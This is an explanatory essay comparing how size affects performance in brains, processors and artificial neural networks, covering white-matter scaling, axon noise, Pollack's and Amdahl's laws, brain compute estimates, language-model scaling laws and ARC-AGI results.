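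Other researchers have found similar exponents. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, got 1.28 for the neocortex in 45 species, and *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* got 1.18 in 18 primates. But Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, deny both that one rule covers all mammals and that evolution has kept the wiring as short as possible. They think the proportion of white matter follows from how the cortex folds. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* also found separate curves for rodents and primates. The dispute is mostly about the explanation, since larger primate brains do have proportionally more white matter.

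Zhang and Sejnowski's rule predicts that a human brain with twice the grey matter would be only about 2.1 times as large, with white matter making up just under 40% of it. Hofman's curve for monkeys, apes and humans is steeper and predicts that white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain. Neither proportion looks disastrous, and the main drawback of following the usual scaling pattern is longer signal delays.

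### Could the neurons be smaller instead?

A brain could avoid these problems by packing smaller neurons into the same space. Primates already pack theirs more tightly than most mammals, but smaller neurons have thinner axons, and thin axons are unreliable.

A neuron produces its electrical pulses by opening ion channels, tiny gates in its surface that let charged particles through. Heat makes these gates flicker open and shut at random. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being open at any moment. An axon with 10,000 gates will have about 100 open, and usually between 90 and 110, so the leak is steady. A thinner axon with 100 gates will have one open on average, but about 8% of the time it will have three or more. Each open gate also changes the voltage more in a thin axon. If enough open at once, they set off a pulse by accident.

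Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" when they are about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres thick. He and his colleagues calculated that the brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false pulses a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* puts the limit lower, at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The problem disappears above 0.5 micrometres, according to the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*.

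Shrinking the rest of the cell also causes accidental firing. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, simulated compartments of a neuron fired by accident more than 10 times a second when they were less than 5 micrometres across, and 30 times a second when they were less than 2 micrometres across. They also had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

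### Is the human brain already near its best size?

Hofman writes that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", but he estimates the best brain size at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of today's brain. He got this estimate by extending the growth curves of primate brains. As the brain gets larger, the neocortex and its wiring take up a growing share of it. The volume left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575, then falls to zero at about 8,750.

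It isn't obvious why the brain should think best when the parts outside the neocortex are largest. Hofman argues that a brain beyond that point would be worse at integrating information, but his curves describe volumes, not how well the brain works. They also extend far beyond the data, since no living primate has a brain larger than ours.

Cochrane and colleagues tried to model performance directly from the speed of axons and the number of connections. They estimated that the best size is about twice the present volume, and that today's brain processes 20 to 30% less information per second than a brain of that size would. If that is right, doubling the brain's volume would improve its performance by only 25 to 43%. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit, and expects only that each addition would bring less benefit than the last.

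Scientific American gives another argument that brains have little room for improvement. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, even though their brains look nothing alike. If evolution keeps arriving at the same design, the design may be hard to improve. That could be true of the circuits, but birds are good evidence that mammals' neurons could be packed more densely. At a macaw's ratio of neurons to brain mass, a human-sized brain would have about 127 billion neurons in its pallium, compared with about 16 billion in our cortex. The ratio would almost certainly fall in a brain that large, but it would have to fall by seven-eighths to cancel the advantage.

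The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2 kilograms, roughly 50% more than average. His case suggests that a person can live with a brain that large, but one case can't show that larger brains think better.

### Do these limits apply to other materials?

All of these estimates are about evolved brains made of living cells. Evolution has to modify parts that already work, while an engineer can start again with a new design. The fastest axons cross the human cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, according to Hofman. In 5 milliseconds, light in an optical fibre travels about 1,000 kilometres. A machine with optical connections could therefore be the size of a country and still send signals across itself as quickly as some of the brain's fastest axons cross the cortex. Its transistors would also switch much faster than neurons fire.

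Physics also limits machines. Very small transistors become unreliable for much the same reason as very thin axons, and larger machines still have longer delays. But machines' limits differ from the brain's, so we can infer very little from the best size for a human brain about the best size for a mind made of something else.

It also says nothing about range, because a signal that arrives late still arrives.

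### What would a larger brain gain?

A person with twice as many neurons as usual, wired in the usual primate way, would probably have about twice as many synapses. Brains seem to store much of what they learn by changing synapses, so this person could store more knowledge. How much this would help is conjecture, because nobody has shown that people forget things for lack of storage space.

A larger brain would probably also have more specialised regions working at the same time, since larger-brained species tend to have more distinct areas in the cortex. The idea that it might have a separate region for chess or Portuguese is conjecture too. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that larger brains divide up their work because they can't keep everything well connected, which wouldn't in itself make them more intelligent.

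Each neuron in a larger brain would take as long to fire as one does now, and signals between distant regions would take up to about a quarter longer unless their axons thickened. The delay would be only a few milliseconds, but it might still matter. In two studies from 2009, people whose brain regions communicated more directly had higher IQs or better working memory, which holds a few items in mind during thinking. The evidence is weak, since one of the studies had only 29 participants. If the pattern is real, a larger brain with fewer direct connections would lose some of the benefit of its extra neurons.

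The overall gain in test scores can be estimated, but not reliably. Doubling an average brain would add about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 8.3 standard deviations. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, the figure from the large meta-analysis of healthy people, the gain would be 30 points. Using the correlation within families gives about 22. But the same kind of calculation fails even for the much smaller difference between men's and women's brains, so there is little reason to trust it here.

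## Does a processor with more transistors compute more?

A processor with more transistors usually runs programs faster, but the gain is smaller than the increase in transistors. Doubling the transistors in a core, the part of the processor that carries out a program's instructions, typically makes it only about 40% faster. Given enough memory, the smaller processor can run any program that the larger one can. Performance here means speed, usually measured with standard programs called benchmarks.

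### What do engineers do with more transistors?

Moore's law, the best-known claim about transistor counts, began as an observation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) pointed out that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the saving disappears. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and he predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this prediction on a line through five data points.

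The doubling of transistor counts later slowed to about once every two years. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports a doubling time of 1.96 years for Intel's leading processors between 1971 and 2000. Moore's law describes how many transistors a manufacturer can afford to put on a chip, but not what the chip does with them.

Newer processors use some of their extra transistors for wider arithmetic. Intel's 4004, which went on sale in 1971 as the first single-chip processor, had 2,300 transistors and handled four bits (binary digits) at a time. To add two 64-bit numbers, it had to add 16 pairs of four-bit pieces in turn, carrying from each pair to the next. A modern processor has a 64-bit adder and does the whole sum at once.

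Many more transistors go into cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. Main memory is on separate chips and is much slower. Gelsinger notes that a single read from main memory used to take as long as a few instructions, but by 2001 it took as long as hundreds. As a rule of thumb, making the cache four times as large halves the number of these reads.

Designers also use transistors to predict upcoming instructions. Programs are full of forks, such as "if the password is wrong, show an error". The processor predicts the more likely path from what happened at that fork before, and starts work on it before the password check is finished. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and takes the other path. Designers can also copy the whole core, so that the chip can follow several sequences of instructions at once.

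### Pollack's rule

Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, compared each new core design with the previous one, as if the same manufacturing process had produced both. Gelsinger reports that a new design took up twice the area but was only 1.4 times as fast. Performance therefore grows roughly with the square root of a core's complexity, so a core with four times as many transistors is about twice as fast.

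Extra transistors bring diminishing returns because designers add the most useful features first. Going from 4-bit to 64-bit arithmetic speeds up almost everything, but few programs need numbers longer than 64 bits. If a processor already predicts 95% of a program's branches correctly, a better predictor can only improve on the other 5%.

The rule is only a rough guide, but it works surprisingly well over long periods. A large processor from 2011 had about 2.3 billion transistors, a million times as many as the 4004, and its clock speed was about 4,500 times as high. The square root of a million is 1,000, so the newer chip should have been about 1,000 × 4,500, or 4.5 million, times as fast. Processors of that time were a little over four million times as fast as the 4004. The close match is partly luck, since the newer chip had several cores and the rule applies to a single core.

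The calculation also shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of transistor count. Processors became about 75 times as fast during the 1990s. Gelsinger attributes a factor of six to designs that used more transistors, which leaves a factor of 12.5, mostly from smaller and therefore faster transistors. In other estimates, design accounts for a larger share. Someone who only plotted speed against transistor count would have attributed the whole improvement to the count, much as someone might attribute the effects of a good diet to brain size.

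Doubling a core's transistors makes it about 41% faster. Peter Cochrane's model of the brain, described in the previous section, predicted a gain of 25 to 43% from doubling the brain's volume. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because slow axons limit the gain in the model, while a core's gain is limited mainly by programs that make little use of the extra circuits.

### Why did clock speeds stop rising?

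A processor's clock sets the pace of its work. The 4004's clock ticked up to 740,000 times a second. By the early 2000s, processors had passed 3 billion ticks a second, or 3 gigahertz, and most now run at only 3 to 6 gigahertz.

The reason is heat. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. In the early 1970s Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens if engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in every dimension and also lower its voltage by 30%. The capacitance falls by 30% and the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as often, so its power becomes

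$$0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times 1.43 \approx 0.49$$

of what it was. It also takes up about half the area, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. The new chip therefore has twice as many transistors, each over 40% faster, and uses no more power than the old one.

By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage much further. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as the voltage needed to switch it on falls. Each round of shrinking cuts a transistor's capacitance to about 0.7 times its previous value and lets it switch about 1.43 times as fast. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice as much power. After three such rounds, a 100-watt processor would use 800 watts. To limit power use, manufacturers mostly stopped raising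 the clock speed, though they kept adding transistors.

In his paper, Gelsinger predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. The transistor count was about right, but the clock speed was too high by a factor of five or more, even though he also warned that power consumption would soon make existing trends impossible.

### When do more cores help?

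Since then, manufacturers have used many of their extra transistors to build more cores. This helps only with work that can be split up. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *n* cores, and the rest has to run on one, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that can't be split among cores limits how much adding cores can speed it up. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes can be split. Ten cores finish it in 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred cores take 10.9 minutes. Even a million cores can't get below ten minutes, because the remaining work has to run on one core while the others sit idle.

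Combining this with Pollack's rule shows how best to use 16 times as many transistors. They could make either a single core 16 times as complex, which is four times as fast at everything, or 16 copies of the original core.

| Share of the work that can be split | Speed-up from one large core | Speed-up from 16 small cores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 6.4 |
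| 100% | 4 | 16 |

The small cores are faster if more than 80% of the work can be split between them. Drawing a picture on a screen splits easily because the colour of one pixel rarely depends on that of the next. Graphics processors have thousands of simple cores for this reason, and they turned out to suit artificial neural networks just as well.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup less when people use extra cores for larger jobs. Suppose the part of the job that can be split grows tenfold, to 900 minutes, and the other part still takes ten. A single core would need 910 minutes, but a hundred cores would need only 19, which is about 48 times as fast. Weather forecasters similarly use larger computers to make more detailed forecasts in the same time.

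### Can an old processor run everything a new one can?

A small old processor can run anything that a large new one can if it has enough time and memory. In 2024 the programmer Dmitry Grinberg used a 4004 to start Linux, an operating system first released 20 years after the chip. He attached extra memory and wrote a program that made the 4004 imitate a processor from the 1980s. Linux took nearly five days to start.

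To imitate the new processor running a particular program on a particular input, the old processor needs enough storage for the program, any input it has to keep, and the most working data the program has to keep at any one moment. It also needs room for the imitating program and a record of the new processor's internal state. The total amount of data that passes through doesn't matter, because the processor can overwrite whatever it no longer needs. For example, a program that adds up a billion numbers as someone types them in only has to store the running total.

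The old processor must also be able to access all of this storage. The 4004 can directly address only a few thousand bytes, but it can access more through an attached memory device, one piece at a time. To match the new processor on every program, not just one, it needs storage that someone can extend whenever it fills up.

If neither machine can be given more storage, the one with more memory can run a wider range of programs. A program that needs 10 gigabytes of working data will run on a computer with 16 and fail on an otherwise identical one with 4. Extra transistors can therefore extend the range when they provide memory that the machine couldn't get any other way, but not when they only make the processor larger.

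A computer can also be too slow to be useful in practice. An autopilot that takes a week to work out how to avoid a mountain can't prevent the crash, even if its answer is correct.

### Is a transistor like a neuron?

A neuron differs from a transistor in more than its number of inputs. Some inputs make it more likely to fire and others make it less likely. Their effect depends on when they arrive, and may also depend on which branch they arrive at. A signal that reaches a synapse doesn't always make it release chemical transmitter. The probability of release can be below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others.

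Synapses also store information where they process it. A synapse stores information as its strength, which determines how much effect a signal has. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists estimates of the information in one synapse, from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. One estimate, based on electron microscope images, is at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports this figure as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits. At 4.7 bits each, the roughly 150 trillion synapses of the neocortex could store about 88 terabytes.

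A processor's transistor count leaves out most of the computer's memory. Ordinary memory chips use one transistor for each bit, so the 16 gigabytes in a typical laptop need about 130 billion transistors, more than most laptop processors have.

A transistor count also leaves out the software. On one Intel design, the score on a benchmark that simulates a quantum computer rose eighteenfold without any change to the hardware, because programmers improved the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the processor. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a processor found in early home computers and game consoles. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not *Space Invaders*. That doesn't show these transistors were specialised for *Donkey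 Kong*, since the same hardware ran both games. Jonas and Kording knew every connection in the chip, but the methods still didn't reveal how it processed information.

One of the largest processors in use in 2026 is the WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, which is about as wide as a dinner plate and has 4 trillion transistors. That is 46 times the number of neurons in a human brain, but only about a thirty-seventh of the number of synapses in the neocortex. Whether the chip is far ahead of the brain or far behind it therefore depends on whether one compares a transistor to a neuron or to a synapse. Processors can also be used together. Forty of these chips would have more transistors than the neocortex has synapses, and large data centres contain many thousands of processors.

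Knowing how many transistors it takes to replace a synapse wouldn't be enough to compare a chip with a brain, because transistors work much faster than synapses. A circuit that did everything a synapse does would need at least dozens of transistors, and possibly thousands. But the average synapse probably receives at most about one signal a second, while a circuit on a chip can do a billion additions in that time. One circuit could therefore do the additions for hundreds of millions of synapses in turn, if memory could supply the synapses' strengths quickly enough.

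### How much computing does a brain do?

A better comparison is how much work each does per second. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) warns that any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation. Researchers ask how many operations a computer would need to do what the brain does.

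Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, mainly approaches this by counting signals. He assumes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. He assumes a low rate partly because the brain's energy supply is limited. By one estimate he cites, if every neuron in the cortex sent an average of 1.8 signals a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

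In the simplest model, each signal arriving at a synapse requires one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and the way each response rises and fades, raises the top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

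Carlsmith checks this range against other methods. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Physics provides a rough upper limit, because erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this limit conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it.

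Later estimates are mostly higher. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>, so it isn't independent support for the figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10<sup>16</sup>, with a hundredfold range of uncertainty. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives figures from 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a biologically detailed, real-time simulation of a human brain would need an exascale computer, which means at least 10<sup>18</sup>.

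Much of the disagreement is about how much detail matters. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, not counting the synapses. A model that tracks the flow of ions through the neuron's surface can take over 1,000 operations per millisecond, or roughly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates as high as 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, for simulating individual molecules.

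The highest figures are poor estimates of what thinking requires. Simulating every molecule in a pocket calculator would also take an enormous computer, even though adding two numbers takes very little computation. Carlsmith's range seems more relevant to performance, although he stresses that nobody knows which details the brain depends on. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on the map now reproduce specific behaviours, though this is still far from simulating the whole worm.

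Cerebras gives the WSE-3's peak speed as 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, using low-precision numbers. This is 125 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, even though the chip has far fewer transistors than the neocortex has synapses, but only a fiftieth of the highest estimate from 2025. The chip has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and storing the strengths of the neocortex's synapses would take about 2,000 times as much. For simulations of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program recalculated them at every step.

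### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced artificial intelligence is extremely dangerous, make a different comparison on the website for their 2025 book. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* starts from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, and says that even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that doing the work of one neural pulse takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. A machine could then do that work

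$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 100} = 10{,}000$$

times as fast as a neuron. At that rate, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares present this figure as an illustration of what physics allows, not a forecast of how much computation a full simulation of a neuron would take. They assume that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state, and that the 1,000 steps reproduce the effects of a pulse as it travels. The figure excludes the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that took many more than 1,000 steps in a row, because biological computation tends to happen in parallel, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus. They also assume that someone has worked out how to make a computer do the right calculations, which is probably the hardest part.

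A hundred pulses a second is too low for the fastest neurons. Carlsmith cites recordings from human brain tissue in which some neurons averaged 338 pulses a second and peaked at 453. These rates reduce the advantage to a factor of between 2,200 and 3,000. But most neurons fire far more slowly, and a transistor can switch several times in one tick of a processor's clock. The exact factor means little, but a large speed advantage seems physically possible.

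A machine that worked like a brain but ran 10,000 times as fast would be expensive. It would need 10,000 times as many operations per second, so Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> becomes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. At the WSE-3's peak speed, this would take between one and 8,000 chips, and about 80 for his middle figure of 10<sup>15</sup>. Holding all the synapse strengths on the chips would take about 2,000, so memory could easily need more chips than arithmetic.

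The machine would also have to be fairly compact. A signal that takes 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex would have to cross the machine in half a microsecond, and light travels about 100 metres through an optical fibre in that time. The machine could therefore be the size of a large building, while one running at the brain's own speed could be the size of a country.

The argument is entirely about performance, and Amdahl's law limits even the performance gains. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast could finish the thinking in about eight hours, but it would still have to wait a year for the cells.

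## Do larger artificial neural networks perform better?

Larger artificial neural networks usually perform better than smaller ones of the same design, as long as they have enough data to learn from. The improvement is steady but slow, and better training can outweigh a large difference in size. Performance here means how well a network predicts text, or its score on a benchmark.

A programmer can build the same artificial neural network at many sizes, train each one on the same text and see what changes. Nobody can do this experiment with brains, because people with larger brains also differ from other people in their genes, bodies and upbringing, and an elephant's brain differs from a mouse's in much more than size.

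### What gets larger?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that change during training. A parameter is more like the strength of a synapse than like a neuron, so a model with 86 billion parameters isn't the size of a human brain, even though the brain has about 86 billion neurons.

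A language model is a network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct token more likely. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0, and 50% gives 0.69.

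### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the models had plenty of text, their loss closely followed

$$L = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. Doubling them cuts it by 5%. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws.

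By this formula, a thousandfold increase in size, from a million parameters to a billion, lowers the loss from 4.0 to 2.4. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 1.8% to 9.3%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

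Larger models also needed less text to reach a given loss. But increasing a model's size helped less and less if the amount of text stayed the same. For the roughly 23 billion tokens of text that Kaplan and colleagues had, their equations predict that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters cuts the loss by about 10%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by about 4%, and the one after that by about 1%.

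These are curves fitted to experiments, and nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating them as local descriptions, because the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another.

### How did a smaller model beat a larger one?

Training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed amount of computation, developers must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra computation mostly to increase model size. Given ten times the computation, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers roughly followed this approach and built models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

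Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that with ten times as much computation, a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they compared Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, with their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training each took about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

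The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. The schedule sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training, so a model measured partway through performed worse than it would have with a schedule planned for that length. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best balance between model size and the amount of training text turned out to be different for larger ones.

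Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The second part comes from having too few parameters and the third from having too little text. *E* is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. A stranger's shopping list might continue with milk or eggs, and even the best possible predictor would sometimes guess wrong, so no network, however large, can reduce the loss below *E*.

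Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 400 for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses at a time.

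### Which parameters count?

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 5.5% of them for any one token. The network contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation needed for each token, although all the parameters still have to be stored in memory.

Neither total nor active parameter count is a reliable guide to how well a model performs. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, compares several open models on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 84.4% with 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 85.0% with 72 billion, and both use all of their parameters for every token. V3 scored 87.1% with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Among these three models, those with fewer active parameters scored higher, although Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 differed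 by only 0.6 percentage points.

This comparison isn't possible for the best-known commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly don't publish their models' sizes. Outsiders can only estimate the sizes or how much computation went into training.

### Did scaling stop working?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many tasks. Every earlier GPT model had used more computation than its predecessor.

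Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers divide computation between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and in post-training, it is trained further on particular skills. Most models once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. In 2024 developers found better ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods could replace about nine-tenths of pre-training. In its illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs as well as one given $200 million and $2 million without them. The exact saving is uncertain and varies between tasks.

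GPT-4.5 disappointed some people, even though it was about as good as its size predicted. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow worked out a trend from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, and its improvement was on that trend or slightly above it.

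*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within a family of Llama models trained in the same way, ten times the computation adds about 0.39. GPT-4.5 gained slightly more than this over GPT-4, 0.49, though two years of better methods should also have helped. To gain another 0.56 from computation alone, GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times as much as GPT-4.5. It probably used less, so better methods must account for the improvement.

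Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given score has fallen about sixfold each year. The range around this figure is wide, from no fall to a fiftyfold one, because they had only three families of four models each and the results differed between families. No fall seems unlikely, because according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that can run on a personal computer match the best models' abilities in less than a year.

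Size still matters as methods improve. If a new method improves models of every size, a developer who can afford a larger model will usually want to use the method on it. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5 for a similar reason. Post-training was a cheap way to improve models only while it was a small part of the total cost.

### Can a tiny network win?

ARC-AGI puzzles look a bit like the pattern questions on an IQ test. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 7 million parameters but beat many large language models on these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller network, CompressARC, which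 trains from scratch on each puzzle.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unpublished | – | 31% |

These scores don't all come from the same puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the gap between TRM and R1 is large, and R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

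TRM makes up for its size partly by reusing the same two layers. It starts with a guess at the answer and some working notes, then passes both through the network repeatedly, which is equivalent to using a network with 672 layers. Increasing the number of layers from two to four lowered its accuracy at sudoku from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because it had only 1,000 training puzzles and started to memorise them. This fits the finding that extra parameters are of little use without extra data.

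TRM is also much more specialised than the models it beat. A version that solved 87.4% of difficult sudokus solved none of the mazes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a copy that scored 40%. It reached this score by attempting 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and taking the most common answer. With one attempt, it scored 29.25%. It also relied on a learned label for each puzzle, and when the researchers replaced the labels with wrong ones, its score fell to zero.

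The count of 7 million parameters excludes these labels. Each label consists of 512 numbers, and TRM has a separate one for every altered version of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the labels could add up to about 490 million numbers. TRM uses only one label at a time, but the labels may well contain much of what it has learned about the puzzles.

Large general models have since moved far ahead. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't built for such puzzles, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with extra software that made it check and revise its answers. The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

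Even there, size is only part of the explanation. ARC Prize gave Astra a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) similarly reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep and condense its earlier reasoning as it worked, without any change to the network.

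### Why would more units help?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks what extra neurons do. They could help someone remember more facts, but it is less clear why 150 billion neurons would be better than 100 billion at a typical IQ question, which gives a person about a minute to complete an unfamiliar pattern.

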